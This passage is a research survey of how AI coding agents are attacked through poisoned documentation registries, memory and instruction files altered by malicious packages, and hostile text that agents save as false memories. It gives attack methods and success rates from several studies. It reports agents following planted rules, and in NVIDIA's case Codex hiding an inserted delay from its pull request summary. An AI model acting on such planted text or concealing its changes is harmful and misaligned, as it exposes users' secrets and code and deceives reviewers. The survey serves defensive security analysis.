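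The test's prompts probably raised the success rates. The system prompt told the agent always to consult Context Hub and to follow the setup steps in its documentation, and the user's request for the Stripe project repeated the instruction to follow those steps. Shmueli didn't test an agent that read the documentation only for reference, without being told to follow it. Shmueli also names only the model tiers, not their versions, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Shmueli has a commercial interest as well, having developed LAP, an alternative that builds its documentation from official API specifications. However, a script did the counting by looking for an exact name, which left little room for bias in that step.

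The test also skipped the step of getting a poisoned guide past Context Hub's maintainers. Shmueli argues that this would be easy, because some documentation changes were merged within hours, sometimes by the team members who wrote them, while security fixes waited without review. According to The Daily Perspective's *New AI Documentation Service Exposes Coders to Poisoning Attack* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Register, the maintainers had merged 58 of 97 closed pull requests, but that number doesn't show how carefully they reviewed each one. The project was also only weeks old, and the detailed vulnerability report that Shmueli says received no public acknowledgement had been open for less than two weeks.

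### Reasons to trust a public registry

A developer can't read every page that an agent retrieves, so in practice trust rests on indirect signs. Some of these help against stale text and others against planted text:

| Ground for trust | Stale text | Planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Some help, because Context7 refreshes popular libraries more often | Makes obscure impostors less likely to be chosen |
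| Review of contributions | Helps when a change is merged, but not as the text ages | Helps if reviewers check each package and instruction |
| Filtering | No help | Catches openly hostile instructions |
| Version pinning | Prevents a mismatch with the installed version | Helps only if it fixes the exact text |
| Official source | Helps if the maintainers keep it current | Excludes strangers, but not a hostile or hacked owner |

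Popularity is weak evidence that the text itself is good. Context7 presents its verified badge as a sign of quality, but an owner who applies gets it instantly by meeting any one of several thresholds, such as 250 GitHub stars or, for a website, links from more than 200 other domains (Context7's *Verify Your Library*). Noma's researchers warn that attackers can manipulate signals like these. Popularity is a better guide to how current the text is, since Context7 refreshes its top 100 libraries every day, according to AltexSoft.

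Context7 screens each piece of public documentation for prompt injection and patterns related to malware. Outdated documentation shows no signs of an attack, so this kind of filter won't flag a page that describes a function the library removed last month. A well-made false dependency also looks harmless, because installation commands are a normal part of documentation. It is unknown how many of these Context7's screening would catch.

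Version pinning means requesting the documentation for a particular release. The newest documentation can be wrong for a project that still uses an older version. When a library moves from version 16 to 17, Context7 keeps the last release of version 16 as a separate entry, so an agent can request the one that matches its project. However, a version number identifies only the library release and doesn't guarantee that everything the service sends with it stays the same. To detect later tampering, a team would need a fingerprint of the text, but that wouldn't help if the text was already malicious when the team pinned it.

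A library's official documentation is usually the best source against both problems. Google runs its own documentation server for Gemini and reports that agents using it together with the skill passed 96.3 percent of its tests. In a shared registry, it is difficult to establish that a source is official. Context7 lets owners prove that they control a repository by adding a key to a file in it. Contributors to Context Hub labelled their own guides as official, and Shmueli recommends replacing the label with cryptographic proof that the contributor controls the relevant web domain.

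Proof of ownership wouldn't have stopped ContextCrush, because the attacker could own the library that carried the hostile rules. Such proof helps a developer who already knows which project they want, but it helps much less when an agent picks an unfamiliar library from a list.

Checks on the resulting code also work differently against stale and planted text. When a package is missing, Majdoub and colleagues' system checks whether it exists in PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and if so installs it automatically. That check would have stopped both of Shmueli's packages, because neither existed. If an attacker had published them first, the system would have installed them. Requiring a person to approve each new dependency would at least give someone a chance to reject it before any of its code runs.

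## Memory and instruction files altered by malicious software: Claude Code and Codex

When a developer installs a package, the package manager may run a script that came with it. The script has the developer's permissions, so it can change any file the developer can, including those an agent loads at the start of a session, such as MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md. These are ordinary text files, and nothing in them reliably shows which program wrote a given line. A malicious package can add instructions to one of them, and the agent later receives those instructions as if they came from the user, the project or its own notes. Other attacks use hostile text to trick an agent into saving a false memory, but here the script writes to the file directly.

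Security researchers have demonstrated such attacks on Claude Code and Codex. They disagree with Anthropic and OpenAI about how much the attacks add to the harm a malicious package can already do.

### Cisco's attack on Claude Code's memory

In 2026, Cisco disclosed an attack on Claude Code that it called MemoryTrap. A user asked the agent to set up a repository, and the agent offered to install the packages it needed with npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript. The user approved, and an installation script made three changes outside the project:

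- It overwrote the MEMORY.md file of every project on the machine.
- It changed Claude Code's global settings so that a hook would add text to the context before every prompt.
- It edited the shell's start-up file so that Claude Code would load its memory even if the user had turned that feature off.

In the version Cisco tested, the harness put the first 200 lines of the memory file into the system prompt, which ranks above the user's messages in the instruction hierarchy. Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and Claude complied each time. Cisco then planted false security guidance and asked where to store an API key, a secret that gives a program access to an outside service. Claude recommended putting the key in a source file and committing it, advised against the usual safer methods and offered to create the files. It did not warn that anyone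 who can read the repository could then read the key.

Cisco shows that the attack can work, but it gives only one conversation for each instruction and doesn't report a success rate or name the model.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* presents MemoryTrap as an example of ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning". OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of software vulnerabilities, lists this as one of ten categories of risk for AI agents. The writer co-leads that category and took part in the Cisco research, so the post isn't an independent assessment.

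### What version 2.1.50 changed

After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50, released on 20 February 2026 according to *Claude Code v2.1.50* (2026). Cisco says this "significantly reduces" the problem, because text in a memory file no longer has the authority of the model's core instructions.

The update did not stop other programs from changing the files. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the harness still loads the start of MEMORY.md in every conversation. Cisco's account of the fix doesn't mention any change to hooks, which remain a documented feature. A script with the user's permissions can therefore still add text to the model's context, though with lower priority.

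Cisco doesn't report repeating the API key test on the new version. Other research suggests that a lower rank gives only partial protection. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, planted instructions in text files in a simulated user's workspace and gave agents ordinary tasks. They chose three kinds of instruction and put each in the file where it would look most natural:

| Planted instruction | File | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
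|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add code that prints the user's private key | CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Install a package version with known flaws | Notes on technical preferences | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Recommend a particular credit card | General rules for the assistant | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Claude Code didn't include any of these files in the system prompt. It didn't even load the notes on technical preferences automatically, so the agent had to open them, yet both Claude models nearly always installed the flawed package. The two larger models always refused to expose the key. How harmless an instruction looks seems to matter at least as much as its rank, but the experiment can't separate the two because each instruction was in a different file.

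For the flawed package, GPT-5.2 accepted the instruction but didn't run the installation, so its rate of zero isn't a sign of caution. In one example, it copied the requirement into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced all four models, so the exact rates are out of date.

### NVIDIA's attack on Codex

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack that doesn't need a memory file. NVIDIA's security team wrote a small Go program that printed "Hello, World!" using a malicious library the team had also written. They asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex worked in a fresh, isolated environment without internet access.

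When the library ran there, it detected Codex's environment and wrote an AGENTS.md file. On an ordinary developer's machine it would have done nothing, which would make the attack harder to notice in testing. Codex found the new file and followed it, inserting a five-minute delay at the start of the program instead of changing the greeting. Codex also added a code comment with an instruction for AI tools not to mention the delay, and the pull request summary did not mention it.

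Git did not track the library's AGENTS.md, so the file wouldn't normally appear in the pull request. A reviewer who read the changed lines there could see the delay, but one who relied on the summary would expect a new greeting.

Here the planted file only had to last for one task. What could persist was the change to the code, if someone merged it.

### The dispute over responsibility

Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine and any script that runs as that user. It intentionally allows such scripts to modify settings and memories. It also pointed out that the attack requires the user to work with an untrusted repository, and it holds users responsible for checking the packages they install. The documentation reflects the same assumption, describing instruction files in the user's home folder as "files you wrote yourself". Claude Code asks for approval before a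 shared project's instruction file can import text from outside the project, but it normally doesn't ask for instruction files in the home folder.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about NVIDIA's report. NVIDIA submitted it on 1 July 2025, and OpenAI asked what the attack added to an ordinary compromised dependency and whether a reviewer would see the change. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond what compromised dependencies and existing services for querying AI models already made possible, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", but argues that agents add a new dimension to the risk.

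The researchers reply that the effect persists, that the planted text looks like legitimate guidance, and that it can reach colleagues through the code. Whether these points matter depends on what the attacker could have done by running code once, without the agent. The comparison below is analysis, not a finding from either demonstration.

| Attacker's aim | Possible without the agent? | What the agent adds |
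|---|---|---|
| Steal keys and files at once | Yes | Little or nothing |
| Keep running after a restart | Yes, through start-up files | Instructions that can remain after someone removes the malware |
| Alter the project's code | Yes, by editing it directly | Changes adapted to each task, in a pull request the developer expects |
| Give the developer bad advice | Hard to do convincingly | Answers from a tool the developer already trusts |
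| Reach colleagues | Yes, with stolen credentials | Spread through code or instruction files that the developer commits |

MemoryTrap partly supports Anthropic on persistence. Its script edited the shell's start-up file, which let it run code every time the developer opened a terminal, so it didn't need the agent's memory to survive a restart. But if a security tool deletes the malicious package, the sentence planted in MEMORY.md is still there, and it may look like a harmless note about the project.

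NVIDIA's example is also weak evidence of extra harm, because the malicious library was already part of the program and could have caused the delay itself. But the agent's edit would remain after the team removed the library. An agent could also adapt a harmful change to its project. OpenAI's reference to existing services seems to answer this point, since malware could send the code to a language model and ask for a suitable change. In NVIDIA's setup, however, the environment had no internet access, so the library could presumably use a model only through the agent.

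An attacker's clearest gain from altering these files is influence over the agent's advice. Malware can put an API key in a source file by itself, but it can't easily convince the developer that the key belongs there. A developer who adopts the practice on the agent's advice may repeat it in projects the malware never touched.

Planted text could plausibly spread to colleagues, but there is less evidence for this. Claude Code's memory files stay on one machine, so the text reaches colleagues only if the developer or agent copies it into something they share. Neither Cisco nor NVIDIA showed a colleague's agent being affected. Gadgil and colleagues found that altered code can influence later sessions. In one series of tests, Haiku added the key-printing code in 6 of 10 first sessions and in all 10 later ones. In the later sessions, it could see the same code in a file from the first session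 or, in some runs, only the planted rule. They attribute the increase to the existing code, which they say made the instruction seem less suspicious.

Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore right that an attacker who runs code as the developer already controls most of what matters on that machine. But a vendor can still do something useful. Version 2.1.50 reduced the authority of whatever malware wrote to memory, even though it didn't stop malware from writing there.

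### Planted guidance on secure code

Cisco's scenario suggests that a few planted lines could steadily make a project less secure. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested this with instruction files that presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering. Three combinations of agent and model completed 36 tasks in C and C++, once without an instruction file, once with a moderately worded one and once with a forcefully worded one. Tests then checked whether the code worked and whether an input known to cause a crash still did so.

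With the malicious file, the share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern across agents or wordings. It rose in four of the six comparisons. About one in seven pairs of runs differed in security, and the run with the file was the secure one in 15 of those 30 pairs, which is consistent with chance variation.

This is a reason for caution about the larger claims, but the experiment was small. Each agent attempted each task once per condition, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only one weakness per task, so an agent could follow the file's general advice and leave out other checks without failing the test.

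Claude Code, which ran Sonnet 5.5, named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it told the user that it had followed an instruction in CLAUDE.md not to add extra checks, and warned that malformed input could still crash the program. The other agent, OpenCode, mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may not read. In 18 sessions it called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it named the file in only four of those final messages. Recognizing the attack didn't reliably protect the code. Compared with the runs without a file, three of the 18 results became insecure and two became secure.

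A model that recognises planted text may still leave it in place. In the repeated tests by Gadgil and colleagues, Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key in all ten runs, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of each one. The GPT models usually removed it and wrote a rule against exposing secrets. Leaving the file alone and asking the user is a reasonable precaution, since an agent that deletes suspicious instructions could delete legitimate ones. The danger is that the user doesn't act on the warning and later switches to a model that is easier to fool.

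### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, reports an attempted attack on a customer's machine. An agent running in the Downloads folder followed an AGENTS.md file there and tried to install `function-color`, an npm package known to be malicious. Forever's software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

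VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that the 13 KB file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and presented the installation as preparation for the user's task. Nobody established how the file got into Downloads. Forever showed that a web page can save a file with a chosen name and contents there without a click, so it could have arrived that way, but malware already on the machine could also have written it.

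Forever then ran the original file with Codex in an isolated virtual machine and tested a similar attack on Claude Code. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 percent of attempts. rulestack puts Claude Code's rate at about half in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*.

If a web page did deliver the file, the vendors' main argument doesn't apply, because the attacker had no code running on the machine beforehand and would have got in through the agent. Forever nevertheless says there is nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch, since the agents followed an instruction file as designed. That seems too generous to the vendors. A harness could, for example, ask the user before loading instruction files from a downloads folder.

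Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder the first time it starts there, and Anthropic says it saves the answer for most folders. If a user accepted Downloads in June, that answer would apparently also cover a file that arrived in October. Starting the agent in a subfolder may not help, because Claude Code also loads instruction files from the folders above. It could therefore load a CLAUDE.md planted in Downloads while working in a project unpacked there. Codex starts looking for instruction files at the project root, so it should not load the planted file.

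The number of people exposed is unclear. Forever reports that about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder, and VPNLab.io adds that Claude Code alone accounted for more than 1,300 such sessions. But the customers are companies, so one employee could be enough for a whole company to be counted. In its summary for managers, Forever instead reports that half of the companies had employees running these agents at all. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, and all the numbers come from its own customers and tests.

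### Google's scans and other attacks in the wild

Google has a broader view through VirusTotal, its service for checking suspicious files. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes using a language model to work out what agent-related files would make an agent or editor do. It divides the files into four groups: those that run commands, those that instruct the agent, those that connect it to tools and services, and those that extend the editor.

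Conventional scanners often miss such files because the text contains no malicious code. One skill file instructed agents to send API keys and configuration files to an outside address, described this as maintenance, and told them not to mention it to the user. It had gone undetected for nearly two months. Another sample, disguised as part of a coding challenge, would download and run code through an editor's task settings. A Google analyst confirmed it was malicious, and related files resembled those in campaigns often attributed to North Korea.

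Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra also report that the number of skill files submitted to VirusTotal with risky or malicious instructions has risen steadily since the start of 2026. They give no totals and caution that not all of these files were harmful. The rise could partly reflect the growing popularity of skills, and a submission doesn't show that anyone's agent followed the file's instructions.

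Attackers have also targeted agents' memory. VirusTotal (2026) lists "Prompt Persistence" among five techniques it was seeing in skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on malicious skills that altered OpenClaw's memory and personality files. These cases resemble MemoryTrap, but they don't show that Claude Code users have been attacked this way.

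The best-documented attacks on Claude Code use settings that run code, so they don't depend on persuading a model. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes malware that entered through a hijacked npm account and added a start-up hook to Claude Code's settings. Each new session in an affected project then ran a program that collected credentials. According to OpenSourceMalware, the malware also wrote an editor configuration file into up to fifty branches of every repository it could reach. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* reports that a related worm, Miasma, used seven configuration files across several agents, editors and package managers.

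These worms confirm the researchers' point that agent-related files can carry an attack from one developer to others. They also support the vendors' point, because they spread with stolen access and ordinary code. An attacker who can add a hook has little need to influence the model through text in MEMORY.md.

### File permissions

Making a memory file read-only gives little protection if the user who owns it can make it writable again, because a malicious script running as that user can do the same. Read-only permissions also pose a problem specific to memory files, because the agent has to be able to write to them and usually runs under the same account as the malware.

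Instruction files are easier to protect because they change less often. An organisation can install a central CLAUDE.md in a system folder that ordinary users can't edit, and set Claude Code to read only those managed instructions. This blocks planted project files, but also legitimate instructions written by a project's developers. NVIDIA suggests using security software to protect the integrity of files such as AGENTS.md.

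Several of Claude Code's controls apply to the agent but not to other programs. According to Anthropic's changelog, an optional setting added on 30 October 2026 stops Claude Code's file-editing tools from writing outside the working folders. An installation script doesn't use those tools, so the setting doesn't restrict it. Anthropic also warns that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user can.

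An operating-system sandbox is stronger, because it also limits the programs that the agent starts. In Cisco's scenario, the agent ran the installation, so a sandbox that kept the installation out of the home folder would have blocked all three changes. The sandbox wouldn't help if the developer ran the same installation in an ordinary terminal.

### Change alerts and review

Alerts work best on instruction files, many of which rarely change. But if 100 developers' agents each saved three notes a day to memory files, the company would get 300 alerts a day, nearly all for legitimate notes. Alerts would be more useful if they included the program that changed the file, since a package installer, for example, has no good reason to edit MEMORY.md.

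The malware must also be unable to alter the alert system. Claude Code can log which instruction files it loads through a hook, but MemoryTrap's script could change the hook settings. In the Downloads case, separate software raised the warning in response to the package, not the planted file.

Reviewing changes helps with files that a team commits. Google recommends that organisations define which agent-related files a repository may contain and require an automated review before merging them. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to review instruction files as carefully as code, and to run security tests on the agent's changes. A keyword search would have missed the researchers' own malicious files, which avoided words such as "security" and "attack".

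Ordinary code review would not have caught MemoryTrap's changes, because they were in the home folder, not the repository. A team could keep a separate version history of its memory files and check the files against it after installing anything suspicious, provided malware on the same account couldn't rewrite that history too. Users can also read the files with Claude Code's `/memory` command, though they have to know there is a reason to look.

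Removing a malicious package should therefore include checking the agent's memory, instruction files and hooks, the shell's start-up files, and any code that the agent wrote in the meantime. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt does not replace these checks. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that such a defence kept many malicious instructions out of memory but gave limited protection against those already stored.

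## False memories that agents write after reading hostile text

An attacker who can't run code on a developer's machine can still try to plant a false memory by putting text where the agent will read it, such as in a document, a web page or an email. During an ordinary task, the agent saves part of that text to its memory as though the user wanted it remembered. In a later session, the agent finds the entry in its context and acts on it.

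Published results range from attempts that rarely worked to an overall success rate of 91.1 percent. The researchers used different models, harnesses and kinds of text, and counted success differently.

### Storing the text and acting on it

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, describes an agent's memory with two operations:

start of session t: cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

end of session t: Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

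Here xₜ is the user's request, ρ is the retrieval step, and cₜ is what it returns to the agent. The trajectory τₜ is the record of the session, and U is the process by which the memory system turns that record into entries. The attacker changes only what a tool returns in one session. That text becomes part of the trajectory, so U may write it to the store M, and ρ can then return it in any later session.

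The attack has to succeed twice, and each stage has its own rate:

storage rate = sessions in which the agent stored the hostile content / sessions in which it read the text

later-session rate = later sessions in which the agent acted on it / later sessions that began with it in the store

Imagine that 100 agents read a hostile document, 70 store its rule, and 42 of those 70 follow it in a later session. The storage rate is 70 percent and the later-session rate is 42/70, or 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives the overall rate of 42 percent. This works only if the later-session rate leaves out the agents that never stored the rule. If a paper instead reports that rate as 42 out of all 100 agents, it is already the overall rate, and multiplying it by the storage rate would wrongly give 29 percent.

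Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, define the rates in this way. They ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model, using OpenClaw and a similar agent called Hermes. On average, the storage rate was 84.2 percent, the later-session rate 59.6 percent and the overall rate 50.3 percent. (The product is 50.2 percent, because an average of products differs slightly from a product of averages.) They also recorded how far each attack got:

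| Step reached | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote something to memory | 91.1% |
| The malicious content was in the store | 84.2% |
| A later session recalled it | 76.1% |
| It influenced the agent's decisions | 53.7% |
| It had the intended effect | 50.3% |

The largest drop comes when the model recalls the entry but doesn't use it. Agents were less selective about what they saved.

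Saving a text can also change its meaning. In one illustration, a supplier's PDF contains a planted payment procedure that is valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details without the date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

The storage rate in *MemSecBench* needs some caution, because some of the hostile content arrives in ordinary user messages. One such message sets a rule to share lock and camera information with an after-sales group without asking again. An agent that remembers a standing instruction from its user is working as intended, so these cases don't test whether it can tell a stranger's text from the user's.

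### Attacks that assumed access to the store

Early research skipped the first stage, in which false records get into the store. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker could already add records and that the user's request would contain a particular phrase, the trigger. They chose the trigger so that the vectors of requests containing it would be close to those of the planted records and far from those of ordinary requests. A similarity search for a request containing the trigger then returned the planted records.

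The researchers tested agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records. Planted records made up less than 0.1 percent of each store. The search returned planted records 82 percent of the time, and the whole attack worked 63 percent of the time. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1 percent. The paper's abstract gives an "attack success rate" above 80 percent, which fits the retrieval figure but not the 63 percent for the whole attack.

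*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack that doesn't need direct access to an agent's records. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions that lead the agent to write false reasoning into its records. For example, a medical agent might record that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves that record and copies its reasoning. Across three agents, the storage rate averaged 98.2 percent and the attack success rate averaged 76.8 percent.

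MINJA assumes that all users share one memory, which isn't true of a MEMORY.md file on a developer's own machine. GitHub's shared Copilot Memory is closer to that setup, though its write-access rule and its checks against the code should make such an attack harder. The agents in MINJA also use feedback from the user to decide whether to save a record, which lets an attacker posing as a user influence what they save.

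### False records of successful work

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) targeted a data-analysis agent in the MetaGPT framework that saves records of successful tasks and retrieves similar ones as examples for later tasks. The attacker supplies a document, such as a README, that looks like ordinary project notes but contains runnable code. When the agent runs the code, it builds a store that mixes legitimate records with false ones. The false records present unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, as methods that have already worked.

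The store held 100 legitimate records and 10 false ones. Srivastava and He then made 12 ordinary requests, such as cleaning a dataset. For each, the software ran a keyword search and an embedding search, took the top three results from both and merged them. In total it retrieved 48 records, of which 23 were false:

share of the store: 10/110 ≈ 9%

share of the retrieved records: 23/48 ≈ 48%

A small example shows how a few entries can have so much influence. Suppose that a store holds 100 honest records, four for each of 25 tasks, and that a search returns three. An attacker adds ten false records, all about publishing a release. When a developer asks the agent to publish a release, 14 records are relevant. If they all match the request equally well, then:

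expected share of false records among the three: 10/14 ≈ 71%

chance that all three are honest: (4/14) × (3/13) × (2/12) ≈ 1%

The false records make up only 9 percent of the store, but the 96 honest records about other tasks don't compete with them, so adding more of those wouldn't help. If the attacker spread the ten false records over ten tasks, a request about any one of those tasks would have five relevant records, and the false one would be among the top three 60 percent of the time. In practice, records don't match equally well, and a false record that resembles the usual request will rank higher. The combination of two searches in MemoryGraft also helps the attacker, because a record has to rank high in only one of them.

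According to the paper's abstract, the agent adopts the unsafe patterns, but the published measurements cover only retrieval, not how often the agent would have followed a false record. The researchers also wrote all the records and requests. The attack depends on the agent running code from a stranger's document, so it is closer to the malicious packages that altered Claude Code's memory than to an attack that only persuades a model.

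### Hostile text in documents and images

The attacker in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* can only publish a document and wait for someone to give it to an agent. The researchers took 30 questions from public question-answering datasets and made four versions of each, adding a different malicious rule to each version. Each rule would make the agent disclose private information during a later task, for instance by inviting an outsider to every new calendar event. They saved each of the 120 versions as plain text, a PDF and an image, which gave 360 samples.

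In the first session, the user asked the agent to answer the question. In a later one, the user asked for something ordinary, such as a new calendar event. The harnesses were Claude Code and OpenClaw, both running models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family:

| Harness | Model | Storage rate | Later-session rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.4% | 82.5% |
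| Claude Code | Qwen3-Max | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Code | Average | 66.9% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3-Max | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| OpenClaw | Average | 73.7% | 55.5% |

The paper defines the later-session rate as a share of "all cross-session trials" and doesn't state whether each of those began with the rule in memory. They almost certainly did. On Claude Code, the later-session rate is higher than the storage rate for every model, which couldn't happen if the later sessions included all the agents that had failed to store the rule. The researchers also report one later-session rate for all three file formats, although storage differed greatly between them. If the rate is conditional, the overall rates are roughly:

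Claude Code: 0.669 × 0.817 ≈ 55%

OpenClaw: 0.737 × 0.555 ≈ 41%

These are estimates because the paper doesn't report overall rates. Claude Code stored the rules less often than OpenClaw but did worse overall.

The way each harness loads its memory might explain this. Claude Code loads the start of its MEMORY.md into every session. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw loads its MEMORY.md only in private sessions, and it also keeps daily logs, which the agent apparently reads only because of instructions in a file. A rule saved in a daily log could therefore go unread. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

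The format of the document made a large difference to storage:

| Format | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 91.4% | 99.4% |
| PDF | 61.9% | 67.2% |
| Image | 47.5% | 54.5% |

The researchers suggest that an agent may be more suspicious of text in a PDF or an image because it usually needs a tool to read it, while plain text enters the task directly. This fits the instruction hierarchy, which ranks a user's message above tool output. If the hostile text was part of the user's message, the agent could judge it by little except its content.

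On Claude Code, the wording of the hostile text also affected how often the agent stored it. The text normally read like a request from the user, and in a separate test the agent stored that version 83.0 percent of the time. Rewording it to sound like someone else's instruction lowered the rate to 54.4 percent, and rewording it as a general rule lowered it to 48.1 percent. On OpenClaw, rewording made almost no difference.

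A user would often have noticed nothing wrong in the first session, because the agents answered between 80.9 and 93.3 percent of the questions correctly across the six combinations of harness and model.

### How long a stored rule keeps working

The researchers also checked whether stored rules lost their effect after the agent had done other work. They gave agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash five harmless question-answering tasks before the request that should trigger the rule. In seven of the eight combinations of harness and rule, the attack still worked at least half the time. For the email rule on OpenClaw, the success rate fell from 36.7 to 10.0 percent.

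They then added a reminder before and after the user's request, telling the agent to get the user's confirmation before saving rules from outside content or disclosing information because of a stored rule. For the calendar rule on Claude Code, the storage rate fell from 83.3 to 6.7 percent for PDFs and from 65.6 to 2.2 percent for images, but only from 96.7 to 84.4 percent for plain text. The later-session rate stayed at 96.7 percent, possibly because the stored note no longer looked like outside content, so an agent had no reason to doubt that the user wanted it.

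A user can still overrule a stored rule. *ZoneClaw* (2026) put a harmless writing rule into an OpenClaw agent's memory that called for a short section on risks in each document. The agent added the section in 14 of 30 tasks. It added the section in only 4 tasks when another note in memory discouraged unrequested additions, and in none when the user's instruction contradicted the rule. This protects a user who happens to give the opposite instruction, but most users won't contradict a rule they don't know about.

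Agents' behaviour can also vary with what they have just seen. Gadgil and colleagues planted instructions in a simulated user's files and ran some of their attacks one after another. When the first attack told the model to install a package version with known flaws, Opus 4.7 did so in 7 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 5. When that attack followed an attempt to expose the user's private key, which Opus refused, neither model installed the package. They suggest that the obvious attack on the key made the models more suspicious of the subtler one.

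The evidence on the later stage is mixed, and the kind of harm matters. When Santos de Moura and colleagues gave agents instruction files that discouraged safety checks, the security of the resulting code hardly changed. An instruction to invite one more person to a meeting may look more like an ordinary preference than an instruction that discourages safety checks.

### Emails that an agent reads in the background

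In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a third condition for a successful attack. Besides storing the false memory and acting on it in a later session, the agent had to give the user no sign of it while reading the hostile email. They tested two situations. In the foreground, a user asks the agent to check the inbox and sees its reply. In the background, a scheduler starts the agent, which contacts the user only if something seems to need attention.

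The researchers trained a small model, MemGhost, to write the emails, using a simulated agent to test its drafts. The real agent then received a single email among harmless ones, and the attacker got no feedback. Each row below covers 56 cases that the researchers had not used in training:

| Agent and model | Situation | Stored | Hidden from the user | All three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
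| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Agent built on the Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| Agent built on the Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |

The second agent is a personal assistant that the researchers built with Anthropic's developer kit, so its results don't apply directly to Claude Code as a coding tool. Of the six models studied, Grok 4.1 Fast in the background had the highest rate of meeting all three conditions, at 91.1 percent.

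Once a false memory was in the store, it nearly always worked. In the background tests, 49 of the 54 memories stored by OpenClaw led to full success, as did 40 of the 41 stored by the other agent. These rates are high partly because the researchers tested only false memories already known to work. They began with 200 candidates, put each directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour. Averaged over six models, false memories about cybersecurity changed behaviour less often than the others, which the researchers attribute to the models' safety training.

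The tests also start with the email already in the inbox. A spam filter might stop some of these messages, though an attacker could send them from a hacked account that the filter allows.

### Why the results disagree

Gadgil and colleagues report that outside text rarely made agents overwrite their own trusted files, even though the agents in their simulated workspace were instructed to save anything useful without asking. But this finding comes from preliminary attempts, for which they give no rate or number of trials. Their main experiments began with the hostile text already in the files.

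| Study | Harness and models | How the text arrived | Stored | Acted on once stored | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgil and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude models, Codex with GPT models | Outside content, preliminary attempts | "Rarely" | 23–63%, average by model | Not measured |
| *When Malicious Instructions Persist* | Claude Code and OpenClaw with DeepSeek and Qwen models | A document from the user | 67–74% | 56–82% | About 41–55% |
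| *MemSecBench* | OpenClaw and Hermes with DeepSeek, MiniMax and GPT models | Workspace files or user messages | 84% | 60% | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, SDK agent with Sonnet 4.6 | Email read in the background | 73–96% | 91–98% | 71–88%, and hidden |

Much of the gap between the first and last rows comes from how much effort went into the attack. Zhang and colleagues also tried five kinds of handwritten email, and none succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. An automated search for better wording reached a 40 percent success rate with GPT-5.4 in the background but failed every time with Sonnet 4.6. Only the trained attacker succeeded against both. Gadgil and colleagues don't describe their preliminary attempts in detail, but if the text was handwritten, the two studies agree.

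How often the attack works also depends on the model. In the background tests, the simplest handwritten email met all three conditions in 78.6 percent of cases with Grok 4.1 Fast, 25.0 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and none with the newer Sonnet 4.6. All of these are older models. Stronger ones may resist better, but that also gives attackers a reason to try harder.

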